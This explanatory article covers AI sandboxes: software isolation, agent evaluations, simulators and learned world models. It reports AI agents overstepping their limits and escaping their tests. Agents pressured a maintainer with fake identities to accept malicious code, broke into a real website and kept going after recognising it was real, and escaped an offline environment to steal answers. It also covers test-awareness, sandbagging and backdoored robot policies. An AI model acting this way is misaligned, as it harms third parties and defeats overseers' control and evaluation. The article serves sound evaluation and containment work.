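# Types of AI sandbox: isolation, simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and field trials

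## What an AI sandbox is and what changes when a system touches the physical world

An AI sandbox is a bounded, monitored environment in which people test an AI system before they trust it in open use. Testers can step in while the system runs, and they record what happens. A sandbox can be a virtual machine with no internet connection, a simulated city for a self-driving car, or a test bench where a real controller drives a simulated motor. It can also be an ordinary street or warehouse where a regulator has agreed to a supervised trial. All are called sandboxes because they limit the harm a failure can do while testers learn how the system behaves.

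### From untrusted programs to supervised trials

The term "sandbox" comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a system that lets an untrusted application run with only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to files or the network. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) describes an early sandbox that loaded a distrusted module into its own region of a program's memory and rewrote the module's code so that it could not write or jump outside that region. This slowed the distrusted code slightly, but modules could exchange data much faster than if they were in separate address spaces.

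Sandboxing is attractive because nobody has to understand the untrusted program. They only have to check the sandbox around it, which is far simpler. *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing*, which reviewed ten years of research from five leading security and systems conferences, found that even specialists used the word loosely. Of 101 candidate papers, 49 used the term and only 14 defined it clearly. The review defines a sandbox as a mechanism that encloses software components to impose a security policy on them. This definition is incomplete for AI testing, because a test must also produce evidence about the system inside. A browser's sandbox only has to stop anything harmful from getting out.

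Financial regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" for something closer to a test. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), proposed a "safe space" where firms could try out new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. In one example, a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The report also proposed a "virtual sandbox", where firms would test on public or shared data without entering the market. So from the start the regulatory sense covered both a live trial and something close to a simulation.

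The EU then wrote the term into law in *Article 57* of its AI Act, which requires authorities in each member state to establish at least one AI regulatory sandbox. This is a controlled framework for developing, training, validating and testing an innovative AI system, in real-world conditions where appropriate. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as August 2027 and reports that some of these sandboxes involve only legal and procedural oversight, with no technical testing. The EU project that coordinates the pilots uses the term "digital sandbox" where structured testing takes place.

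### What a sandbox consists of

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, bring these uses together by defining a sandbox through its parts, of which there are eight. Take a warehouse robot that finds boxes with a camera, picks them up with an arm and receives its orders over a wireless link. A learned rule, which roboticists call a policy, turns the camera's images into movements. If the makers test this robot in a fenced-off aisle, the parts look like this:

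| Part | What it covers | In the warehouse test |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | The model together with the software and hardware whose behaviour the testers judge | The policy, the control software, the camera, the arm and the radio |
| Environment | The surroundings that the system senses and acts on | The aisle, its shelves and boxes |
| Boundary | Whatever limits what the system can reach or harm | The fence, a force limit on the arm, a network with no route to the live order system |
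| Controllable inputs | The conditions that testers can vary | Lighting, box weights, delay on the radio link |
| Monitors | The instruments that measure what happens | Force sensors, an overhead camera, message logs |
| Interventions | The ways to act on a test while it runs | An emergency stop, a reset, a switch to manual control |
| Records | The material that lets someone else review the result | Software versions, scenarios, time-stamped traces, approvals |
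| Residual risk | The harm that remains possible with every control in place | A crushed box, or a technician's hand inside the fence |

The list helps find what a test lacks. Singh and colleagues mention a robotics simulator that models contact well but keeps no trace that would explain a controller's failure, and a network for staging cyberattacks that logs a break-in in detail but doesn't model the machinery connected to it. Testers also may not vary every input they can. For example, a test in an aisle with dimmable lights provides evidence about how a system performs in the dark only if someone turned the lights down.

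Singh and colleagues propose stating the limits of such a test along with its result. Testers would report that, in a given sandbox and with stated assumptions, interventions and measurements, the system showed a certain property over the scenarios they ran, with some uncertainty. A claim about real-world use, the deployment claim, is a further inference. It goes only as far as the assumptions justify, and it can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on.

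The six kinds of assumption concern fidelity (how closely the test matches reality in a named respect, such as images or timing), the range of events covered, what the monitors cannot see, containment, the transfer of results to the intended setting, and who reviews the records. Writing them down makes it easier to identify which assumption was wrong after a failure. If the arm's force spikes between two sensor readings and nobody notices, the assumption about monitoring was wrong. If the arm hits a shelf only when the policy's answer arrives late, the assumption about timing was wrong.

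A benchmark is narrower than a sandbox. It fixes the tasks and the scoring so that different systems' results can be compared. For the robot, a benchmark might be a few thousand stored photographs of shelves, with the position of every box labeled. The policy's answer for one photograph doesn't change the next. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the arm nudges a box and it slides behind another, the policy has to cope with a view that its own mistake produced. Testing on the photographs can measure the error rate for finding boxes, but not how the policy handles this feedback. In practice, benchmarks and sandboxes overlap. WebArena, a benchmark for software agents, includes its own self-hosted web applications, and Singh and colleagues list it among the sandboxes.

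### Archetypes, stages and what is real

Singh and colleagues sort sandboxes into five archetypes. Simulation-based sandboxes put the system in a modelled world, where testers can safely repeat and vary a scenario; the usual mistake is to assume that the results carry over to reality. A digital-twin sandbox models one particular asset, such as a specific robot in a specific warehouse, and keeps the model up to date with the asset's own data, but this connection also gives attackers a way in. Security sandboxes let testers stage attacks and faults, but the results mislead if the imagined attacker is too weak or if nobody models the physical damage. Regulatory sandboxes add supervision by an authority, which outsiders can mistake for technical approval. Agent-based sandboxes give a software agent tools, websites and multi-step tasks, but may not reproduce the consequences of a mistake, such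 as an emptied bank account.

A team can combine several types of sandbox. It might connect a simulator to a cyber range (a contained network for staging attacks and defences) and to a bench of real hardware, then use the combined system in a supervised pilot. Every connection needs its own checks, because commands or data may cross the sandbox boundary there.

Engineers who build vehicles and machines tend to think in stages. They start with simulation. Software-in-the-loop (SiL) testing then runs the deployed software against a simulated plant, which is the physical process that a controller acts on. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) testing connects real devices to a plant that a computer simulates in real time. A field trial puts the system into real conditions under supervision and with restricted authority, and monitoring continues after release. Each stage removes an assumption and adds a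 danger. HiL testing, for instance, provides real timing measurements, but it is also the first stage at which a bad command can damage equipment. Engineers still need the earlier stages after they reach field trials, because they cannot reconstruct a software fault from a trial if nobody logged it. They also need tests on real hardware, because simulation cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds.

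The archetypes describe what a sandbox is for, and the stages describe how far testing has got. Neither directly shows which parts of a test were real, which is easy to lose track of. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, observes that engineers often confuse a model with the thing it models. For example, they call "the system" stable when they have shown only that their equations are. The account below therefore orders test environments by what is real and what is modelled in each. For the warehouse robot, the main ones compare as follows.

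| Test environment | Real | Modelled, staged or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated software environment | The planning software and the commands it issues | The accounts, orders and machines those commands would reach |
| Simulation | The policy | The camera images, the arm, the boxes and the passage of time |
| Software in the loop | The deployed software | The robot's own computer, the arm and the boxes |
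| Hardware in the loop | The control computer and its connections | The boxes, and often the arm |
| Cyber range | The network software and the attacks | Often the machinery behind the network |
| Laboratory | The whole robot | The aisle and the choice of situations |
| Shadow operation | Live orders and live camera images | All of the robot's authority: its outputs control nothing |
| Field trial | The warehouse, its staff and its orders | Part of the robot's authority |

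A digital twin is a simulation because it is still a model, even when live data keeps it current. A regulator may supervise any of these tests, which adds legal conditions to the sandbox's boundary but does not change which parts are real and which are modelled.

### Three questions about the physical world

Most of that table applies to the warehouse robot but not to a chatbot that drafts emails. How much of it applies depends on whether a system senses, acts or communicates through a physical process.

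A system is digital if the answer to all three questions is no. An embodied system senses and acts through its own body, as a robot or a car does. "Cyber-physical" is a wider term, coined around 2006 by Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation. Lee uses it for computers that monitor and control physical processes, usually with feedback loops in which each side affects the other. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Special Publication 1500-201, 2017) describes these systems as interacting networks of physical and computational components, and its longer definition also includes sensing, actuation and communication. The warehouse robot is both embodied and cyber-physical, while an automated water works is cyber-physical but has nothing one would call a body.

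Strictly speaking, every computer communicates through a physical process, so the answer to the communication question counts as yes only when delay, loss or interference on the link can change what the system does in a way that matters to the test. A half-second pause is a nuisance in the email chatbot but may cause a moving robot arm to collide with something.

Sensing adds noise and calibration errors. A camera blurs when it moves, and reflective material distorts the returns of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A sandbox that supplies only clean images can't reveal the failures this noise causes. Calibration errors are just as harmful. A camera two degrees out of line misplaces a box one metre away by about three and a half centimetres. Sensing also opens a route for attack. Singh and colleagues cite experiments on robot policies with a hidden backdoor, which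 perform normally until a particular object enters the camera's view. Those experiments took place in simulation, so they don't show whether the trigger works on real hardware.

Acting in the physical world adds force, wear and irreversible harm. A simulated grasp may look perfect and still leave the contact force unknown, and a gripper pad that holds a carton on the first day may let it slip after months of use. A tester can reset a simulation but cannot undo a broken wrist. The boundary therefore has to include physical devices, such as interlocks and emergency stops, that limit the arm's energy whatever the policy commands. A software agent with access to real accounts can also take irreversible actions, but testing it requires evidence about permissions rather than contact forces.

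Communication adds delay, loss and interference. Suppose a box moves along a conveyor at half a metre per second and the robot receives its position 200 milliseconds late. The arm then reaches ten centimetres behind the box, even if the policy has made no error. How much delay matters depends on the task. A hard real-time system must meet every deadline, a firm one discards late results, and a soft one tolerates some delay with lower quality. An average can hide the dangerous delays, so Singh and colleagues call for the full distribution of delays and missed deadlines under the load the system will face in use. Counting lost packets is also not enough, because a network fault can alter the state a controller works from before the fault shows up in the packet count.

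In a feedback loop, these problems compound. A late image leads to a misplaced reach, the reach shifts a box, and the next image shows a scene that no tester planned. Repeating the test may not reproduce the failure. Lee notes that software and physical equations are each deterministic as models, meaning that given inputs produce exactly one behaviour, but that cyber-physical systems combine them in a way that loses this property. Evidence about one channel also cannot replace evidence about another, so good camera images in a simulator are no reason to trust its contact forces.

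### Verification and validation

When part of a test is modelled, both the software and the model need checking. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the model its makers specified, and validation checks that the model represents the real thing well enough for the intended use. For example, a simulator might use a friction equation to compute how a carton slides in the robot's gripper. If halving the time step changes the answer a lot, verification has found a problem with the solver. If the answer is numerically exact but real cartons are dusty and slide further, the model has failed validation.

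Verification alone sometimes cannot identify a single right answer. Lee describes two billiard balls that strike a stationary third from opposite sides at exactly the same instant. If the masses differ, more than one outcome satisfies Newton's laws. A deterministic simulator produces only one of them, and even a flawless solver gives no basis for choosing it. Extra detail also does not always make a model more accurate. The fine physics of a collision depends on parameters so uncertain that, in Lee's view, a much simpler model may predict the result just as well.

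How much validation is enough depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A crude friction model may be enough for finding bugs in the robot's route planning, where an error wastes an afternoon. But for a claim that the arm is safe to work beside people, Singh and colleagues argue that every channel the safety argument relies on needs its own evidence, from the camera to the contact forces to the timing of the stop.

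## Isolated software environments

A language model that only writes text needs little containment during a test. An agent needs more because it uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service, so its mistakes can affect real systems. Testers usually run agents in isolated software environments, where their commands are actually executed, but on copies of those systems or stand-ins for them.

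### What each layer separates

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls. Other layers limit where the program can connect and what it can log in to.

| Layer | What it keeps apart | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | A program and the files or functions it has no right to use | The kernel, and everything the program's user account may touch |
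| Container | Each program's view of files, processes and network | The host machine's kernel, which all containers share |
| User-space kernel | The program and the host's kernel | A short list of host system calls |
| Small virtual machine | Each workload, which gets its own kernel | The software that runs the virtual machine |
| Full virtual machine | A complete guest operating system with imitated devices | The same software, with more device code to attack |
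| Network allow-list | The test and every address that is not on the list | The services on the list |
| Scoped or dummy credentials | The agent and any account outside the task | Whatever a credential still opens |

Containers start within milliseconds, according to a comparison by the cloud company Northflank, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. The *Security Model* of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describes kernel bugs that a program can reach through system calls as the most common kind that attackers exploit. gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host's kernel. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program, handles every system call with its own code and never passes one straight to the host. It can make only a few kinds of request to the host, so a bug in it does not immediately expose the machine. Programs run somewhat slower under gVisor, and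 some may not work because the Sentry leaves out specialised functions.

A virtual machine has its own guest kernel and imitated hardware, but gVisor's developers warn against assuming that virtual machines are always safer, because the code that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. They have a commercial or professional interest in their own product, but they are right that security depends on what a particular setup exposes, not on its label. Side channels, which leak information through the physical behaviour of a shared processor, remain a risk with all of these layers.

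Protecting the host also does nothing about connections that testers open on purpose. A perfectly sealed virtual machine can still email a real customer if it has access to a mail server. A network allow-list deals with this by blocking every address except the few that the test needs. Deny-lists, which block only the items on them, tend to leave gaps. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviews 39 papers, including a study of 1,709 real deny-lists for commands. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of those lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The study didn't cover network addresses, but anyone who writes a deny-list of addresses also has to anticipate every bad case.

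Credentials also need limits. A scoped credential might allow refunds of up to £50 on a test account and nothing else. It can also expire. Rashidi describes a design that withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. A dummy credential looks real but gives no access, so testers can see whether an agent tries to misuse it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three axes: tooling (which tools the agent has and whether it can run code), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on) and network (what the agent can reach outside the sandbox). Testers can set each axis separately, so a test can strictly protect the host while leaving network access open.

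### One test from snapshot to reset

Suppose a shop wants to test an agent that handles returns. A customer writes that a £40 lamp, order 212, arrived broken. The testers start from a clean snapshot, a saved copy of an environment with a mail inbox, a payment tool and a database of 500 invented orders.

The model usually stays outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, the framework sits outside too and sends commands into the sandbox when the model requests them. AISI's *Sandboxing* gives shell commands as a typical example of work that belongs inside. Each test case can start with its own files. The shop's agent reads the email and requests a lookup of order 212. The framework runs the lookup in the sandbox and returns the result, and the agent chooses its next step. This cycle repeats until the agent submits an answer, gives up, or reaches a limit on steps or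 on tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. The testers might make the payment tool return an error on the first try, to see whether the agent checks what happened or pays twice.

A grader then checks the final state. It should look at the database as well as the agent's closing message, because an agent can report a refund it never made. The correct result is one £40 refund on order 212 and no change to the other 499 orders. The grader also needs the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, because an agent could reach the correct result after reading other customers' bank details.

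Finally, the testers discard the environment and restore the snapshot, so that the next run begins from the same point. Resets have to be fast when a campaign includes thousands of runs. One design in Rashidi's survey saves only what changed between two states and restores the earlier one in under ten milliseconds. But a reset can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as an email the agent has sent to a real customer.

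### What repeated runs measure

Tests in isolated software environments are good at measuring whether an agent finishes a task, how it uses tools, whether it recovers from errors, and how repeatable the results are. Two older designs are WebArena, which uses self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which gives agents tools that keep state, so one call can change what the next returns. Singh and colleagues rate the evidence from such tests as potentially strong on what the testers observed and whether others can reproduce it, provided the test has fixed versions and complete trajectories. They rate evidence that permission limits would hold on a real account as absent. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can complete tasks with the sandbox's tools, but not that it would use real accounts safely.

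*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent evidence from tests run jointly by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission. It stresses that the aim was to improve methods, not to rank models. One part tested, in nine languages, whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The other gave two openly released models, called E and F, two sets of cybersecurity puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle.

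Repeated attempts at the same puzzle often gave different results, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's ability. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, Model F solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. The uncertainty in the overall success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than any setting the testers varied. Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on the easier set and about a tenth on the harder one.

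The trajectories showed differences between the models that were not visible in their success rates. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and called at least one nonexistent tool in a third of all runs. Model E rarely gave up, but in 28.9% of runs it made exactly the same tool call three or more times in a row. On the harder puzzles, it used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of failed runs, but doubling the budget added almost no successes. Before the main test, Seah and colleagues suggest finding the point where extra tokens stop helping and trying other settings on a few tasks, because one setting hurt one model but did not affect the other.

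### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

An agent can fail a test because the test itself is broken. One puzzle in the joint exercise told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent had to download a file that opened normally in a web browser but that the sandbox could not reach. Both models failed it all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Seah and colleagues point out that the agents could still have reached a solution in other ways, so the bugs did not necessarily cause all of these failures. But the published success rates may be too low, especially for Model F.

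Graders make mistakes too. Checking a refund in a database is easy, but deciding whether an agent behaved safely takes judgement, and testers often use another language model to do it. In the fraud and leakage tests, one judge model's grades differed from those of human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both models were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge model's output said that the agent had started on a harmful task but still graded the result as an outright refusal. People also disagreed at times, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

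With errors of this size, a difference of a few points between two agents means little. The exercise had only 156 tasks per model and language, each run once. On average, the graders passed one agent on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. That gap is probably real, but a gap of 2 points would be about three tasks.

Even when a "pass" on a safety test is correct, the agent may have passed only because it lacked the ability to do the harmful task. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often completed only part of a harmful task that they finished in English. They stopped short because they failed to operate the translated tools, not because they refused. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A safety test therefore needs a matching test of ability to distinguish refusal from failure.

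### Tools without consequences

The tools in the fraud and leakage tests imitated actions without performing them. This protected real people but made the tests less realistic. Agents kept using search terms that work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the stand-in for its search function did not accept them. Some hidden malicious instructions looked so artificial that agents copied them as plain text instead of treating them as instructions. A grader would record that as resistance to an attack, although a better-written attack might have worked.

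Some of the original test sets used a language model to imitate the tools. The model can respond to almost any request, but it may give two agents different answers to the same request. The organisers wrote the tools by hand so that they could compare languages fairly, but this left less room for unexpected actions.

More realistic tools would fix the search function, but the shop's sandbox would still lack the consequences of the agent's actions. No bank questions the refund, and no customer learns that the agent pays without asking for a photograph and returns the next week with a second broken lamp. Trials in which agents run real businesses do produce such reactions, but they also cause real losses.

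### Models that recognise a test

Some agents in the joint exercise wrote that they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and filled in an application for a US social security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In the 156 English tasks given to each agent, graders noticed at least two such cases from one agent and five from the other. The true numbers could be higher, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so.

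If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. It might also underperform on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed with the report about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect unwanted aims or behaviour. It saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

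Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports an AISI experiment in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with restricted network access and asked it to find out where it was and why. The agent still concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, identified AISI, worked out a staff member's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. Because they had told it to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would look for this information during an ordinary task.

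Removing every identifying detail may not help, since an empty environment is itself a sign of a test. Seah and colleagues instead recommend making tasks and tools more realistic, down to the formats that popular websites use. Testers can also take recorded requests from real users, remove the personal details and let a new model continue from there. The requests are genuine, but the recording covers only what the earlier model did. If the new model calls a different tool, someone has to invent the tool's reply, which makes the environment partly artificial again.

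Realism carries a risk of its own, because a model can make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as part of a test.

### The containment incidents of July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. The testers allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They also switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

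A review of the transcripts found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but the agents' network access was far wider than the task required. OpenAI (2026), whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not cover what they could do on the open internet.

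Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. Most of these actions came from one sustained line of activity, and the runs affected each other, so these figures don't give a failure rate of one in five. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Restoring a snapshot could not remove any of this, so it was wrong to assume that each run started afresh.

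AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible within the permitted scope. An error in a task can therefore affect safety as well as scores. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. It is now building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and testers will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that every task has a solution within its scope.

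In a separate case, a misconfiguration left internet access on during an exercise, although the models' instructions said they had none. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had built the exercise around a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. Models from more than one developer reached the real site and broke into it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.7 did so and reached several hundred rows of real data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but did not stop.

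Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had checked the name when they designed the exercise but missed the little-known domain. Irregular now plans to recheck names and setups before each run, since someone can register a new domain at any time.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found two more incidents, in one run each. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and then published the package. In the other, a newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic first explained, in July, that the models had mostly acted on a false belief, because the prompt had told them they were offline. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident and contradicted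 that explanation. A model's written statement that its target is simulated is therefore weak evidence of why it acted.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left an environment meant to have no internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*).

### Testing the boundary itself

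Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it underestimates them. This is a fair point, but it means testers also have to verify the boundary. AISI built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can break out of a container, with a hardened virtual machine around it to catch any that do. Rashidi reports that capable models can find and exploit the known weaknesses included in the benchmark, and that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

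To catch an open network like the one in Irregular's exercise, someone has to try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before the first run and confirm that it fails. A container test would not have revealed the problem. Testers can check credentials the same way, by trying them on accounts outside the task. They can also stage a harmless violation and time how long the monitors take to report it. AISI's alarm came from general security monitoring, not from anything designed to watch the test. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools work poorly in cyberattack exercises, because the permitted behaviour already looks suspicious.

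Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards is not enough, because the sample will probably miss rare incidents. Irregular says its incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one incident.

Clear instructions help, and Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. But an instruction cannot block an action, so a sandbox also needs a boundary that holds when the agent ignores or misreads what it was told. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts.

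Software isolation can be enough for a purely digital system if testers have checked the boundary in this way and the stand-in accounts and tools represent the consequences that matter. The shop's refund, for example, is an entry in a database, and a sandbox can contain the whole database. For the warehouse robot's planning software, a sandbox can record an order to move the arm to shelf four at full speed and keep that order from reaching a real arm. But it can't show whether the arm would have crushed a box or hit a technician, because that depends on masses, distances and stopping times that the sandbox doesn't include.

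## Simulated physical worlds and digital twins

A simulator adds the masses, distances and stopping times that an isolated software environment leaves out. It calculates them from a model, so the warehouse robot can make repeated mistakes without damaging real boxes. But the results depend on how well the model matches real boxes. Roboticists call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and in the real world the "reality gap".

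### One cycle of the loop

A closed-loop simulator repeats five steps, each of which can introduce errors. It renders the sensor data, such as the image from the robot's camera. The policy uses this image to choose an action. The simulator then applies the action to the motors, solves the equations of motion for the arm and the boxes, and advances the clock by a fraction of a second. The next image shows the new scene.

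Rendering is inaccurate when the simulated scene lacks something present in the real one, such as low sun through a loading door or glare from plastic wrap. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test of robot control, noisy images and an obstructed lens lowered the scores of all four language models tested. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, Claude Opus 5.5's score fell the least and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell the most.

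The second step runs the real policy but may not test its speed. If the simulated clock stops while the policy computes, a policy that takes half a second to respond does as well as one that takes ten milliseconds. Only a real-time test can show whether the policy is fast enough.

The third step often assumes perfect motors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the causes of the gap and notes that simulators rarely model the battery. Its voltage drops under a heavy load, and the motors then deliver less torque than the policy commanded. Real joints also have some play, and arms bend and vibrate.

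Contact causes much of the trouble in the fourth step. To save computing time, simulators may reduce a contact to a few points or treat it as a stiff spring, although real materials deform and real friction changes with speed. The friction coefficient alone can determine whether a test succeeds. Suppose the gripper squeezes a carton from both sides with a force of 20 newtons. With a coefficient of 0.5, friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20 newtons, which is enough for a 1.8-kilogram carton that weighs about 17.7 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.4, friction supports only 16 newtons and the carton falls.

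The last step divides continuous motion into jumps. An arm moving at one metre per second travels a centimetre in a ten-millisecond time step, so it can be in front of a thin cardboard flap at one calculation and behind it at the next. Shorter time steps reduce these errors but take more computing time. Small errors also add up over a long task.

A driving simulator must also model how other road users behave, and people are harder to model than inanimate objects. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset patterns or react in basic ways. If every simulated driver brakes when the car under test pulls out, the car's policy can learn to pull out without waiting for a gap.

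Training makes such errors worse, because it rewards a policy for whatever works in the simulator. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) gives the example of navigation policies that take shortcuts through spaces a real robot couldn't cross. A test in the same simulator would count these shortcuts as successes. The paper also cites work by Truong and colleagues suggesting that a less detailed simulator can produce policies that navigate better in the real world, so adding realism may not solve the problem.

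### Explicit physics and learned worlds

MuJoCo, Isaac Lab and CARLA all calculate motion from equations that people wrote. MuJoCo is a physics engine that researchers use for robot arms, hands and legs. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab runs many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors. CARLA simulates city driving, including traffic, weather and a car's sensors. Singh and colleagues point out that all three expose parameters that engineers can check against measurements. If a simulated carton slides too far, an engineer can look up its friction coefficient and compare it with the value measured by dragging a real carton across a real shelf.

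A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to generate the next observation from earlier observations and the robot's actions. It has no friction coefficient to look up. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compresses each camera image into a small grid of numbers. A second network predicts the next grid from the recent grids and the robot's actions. A decoder turns the prediction back into an image, the policy chooses its next action in response, and the cycle repeats.

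Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can accumulate until the robot drifts out of position or objects dissolve. Wang and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier frames during training, which makes the network less sensitive to errors in its own predictions. Their model stays stable for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. It needs only images and actions, and it can handle ropes and piles of small objects, which are hard to describe with equations. Policies that did well in it also tended to do well on real robots.

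However, stability doesn't guarantee correct physics. Training rewards a network like this for predicting images close to the recorded ones, with no term in the objective for mass, force or momentum. An empty carton and one full of books can look identical until something hits them, so the image alone doesn't determine what happens next. A collision also takes up only a few frames and a small part of each image, so a network can get it badly wrong and still have a low average error.

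In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with generated videos of car crashes. They reconstructed each car's path from the video, estimated its mass and compared the total momentum just before and just after impact. Their residual is the size of the change divided by the sum of each car's mass times its speed before impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 10 metres per second hits an identical parked car, the pair should still have 15,000 kilogram-metres per second of momentum just afterwards. If the video instead shows both cars stopped at that point, the residual is 1.

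The average residuals of eight video models ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. In one clip from Google's Veo 3.1, two vehicles almost stopped at impact and then sped up again, although the images looked coherent. Reference crashes scored 0.31 rather than zero, probably in part because speeds are hard to recover from video. Clips in which the cars never touched automatically received a residual of 1. A high average can therefore mean that a model produced impossible crashes or often produced no crash at all, either of which would invalidate a crash test.

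*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler scenes and laws that can be checked without knowing the scale of the image. A ball dropped from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time. A ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise a quarter as high as it travels, if it lands at the height it started from. Across 40 such tasks, the best of eight video models, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored at least 93 on water levels in connected vessels. But they averaged 26.61 on free fall, even though every video passed the check for visual consistency, which is worth up to 15 points. No model scored above 26.06 on a collision between equal masses. Animations that obeyed the laws got about 97.5 on the physics part, so faulty measurement is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

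These were general video models that worked from a prompt, usually with a starting image, so their scores don't carry over directly to a model trained on one robot's actions. Still, the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that video models commonly break conservation of momentum and let solid objects pass through each other. Singh and colleagues therefore call for separate physical checks whenever a safety claim relies on a learned world model. They also warn that an attacker who tampers with the world model's weights can change a test's result without changing the policy.

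Some developers combine the two approaches. *Contact-UAN* (2026) uses a physics engine for rigid-body motion and contact, and learns only a correction for how a humanoid's motors respond. This confines any error in the learned part to the motors. The correction does not cover the effects of motor temperature or of one motor on another.

### Fitting parameters and varying them

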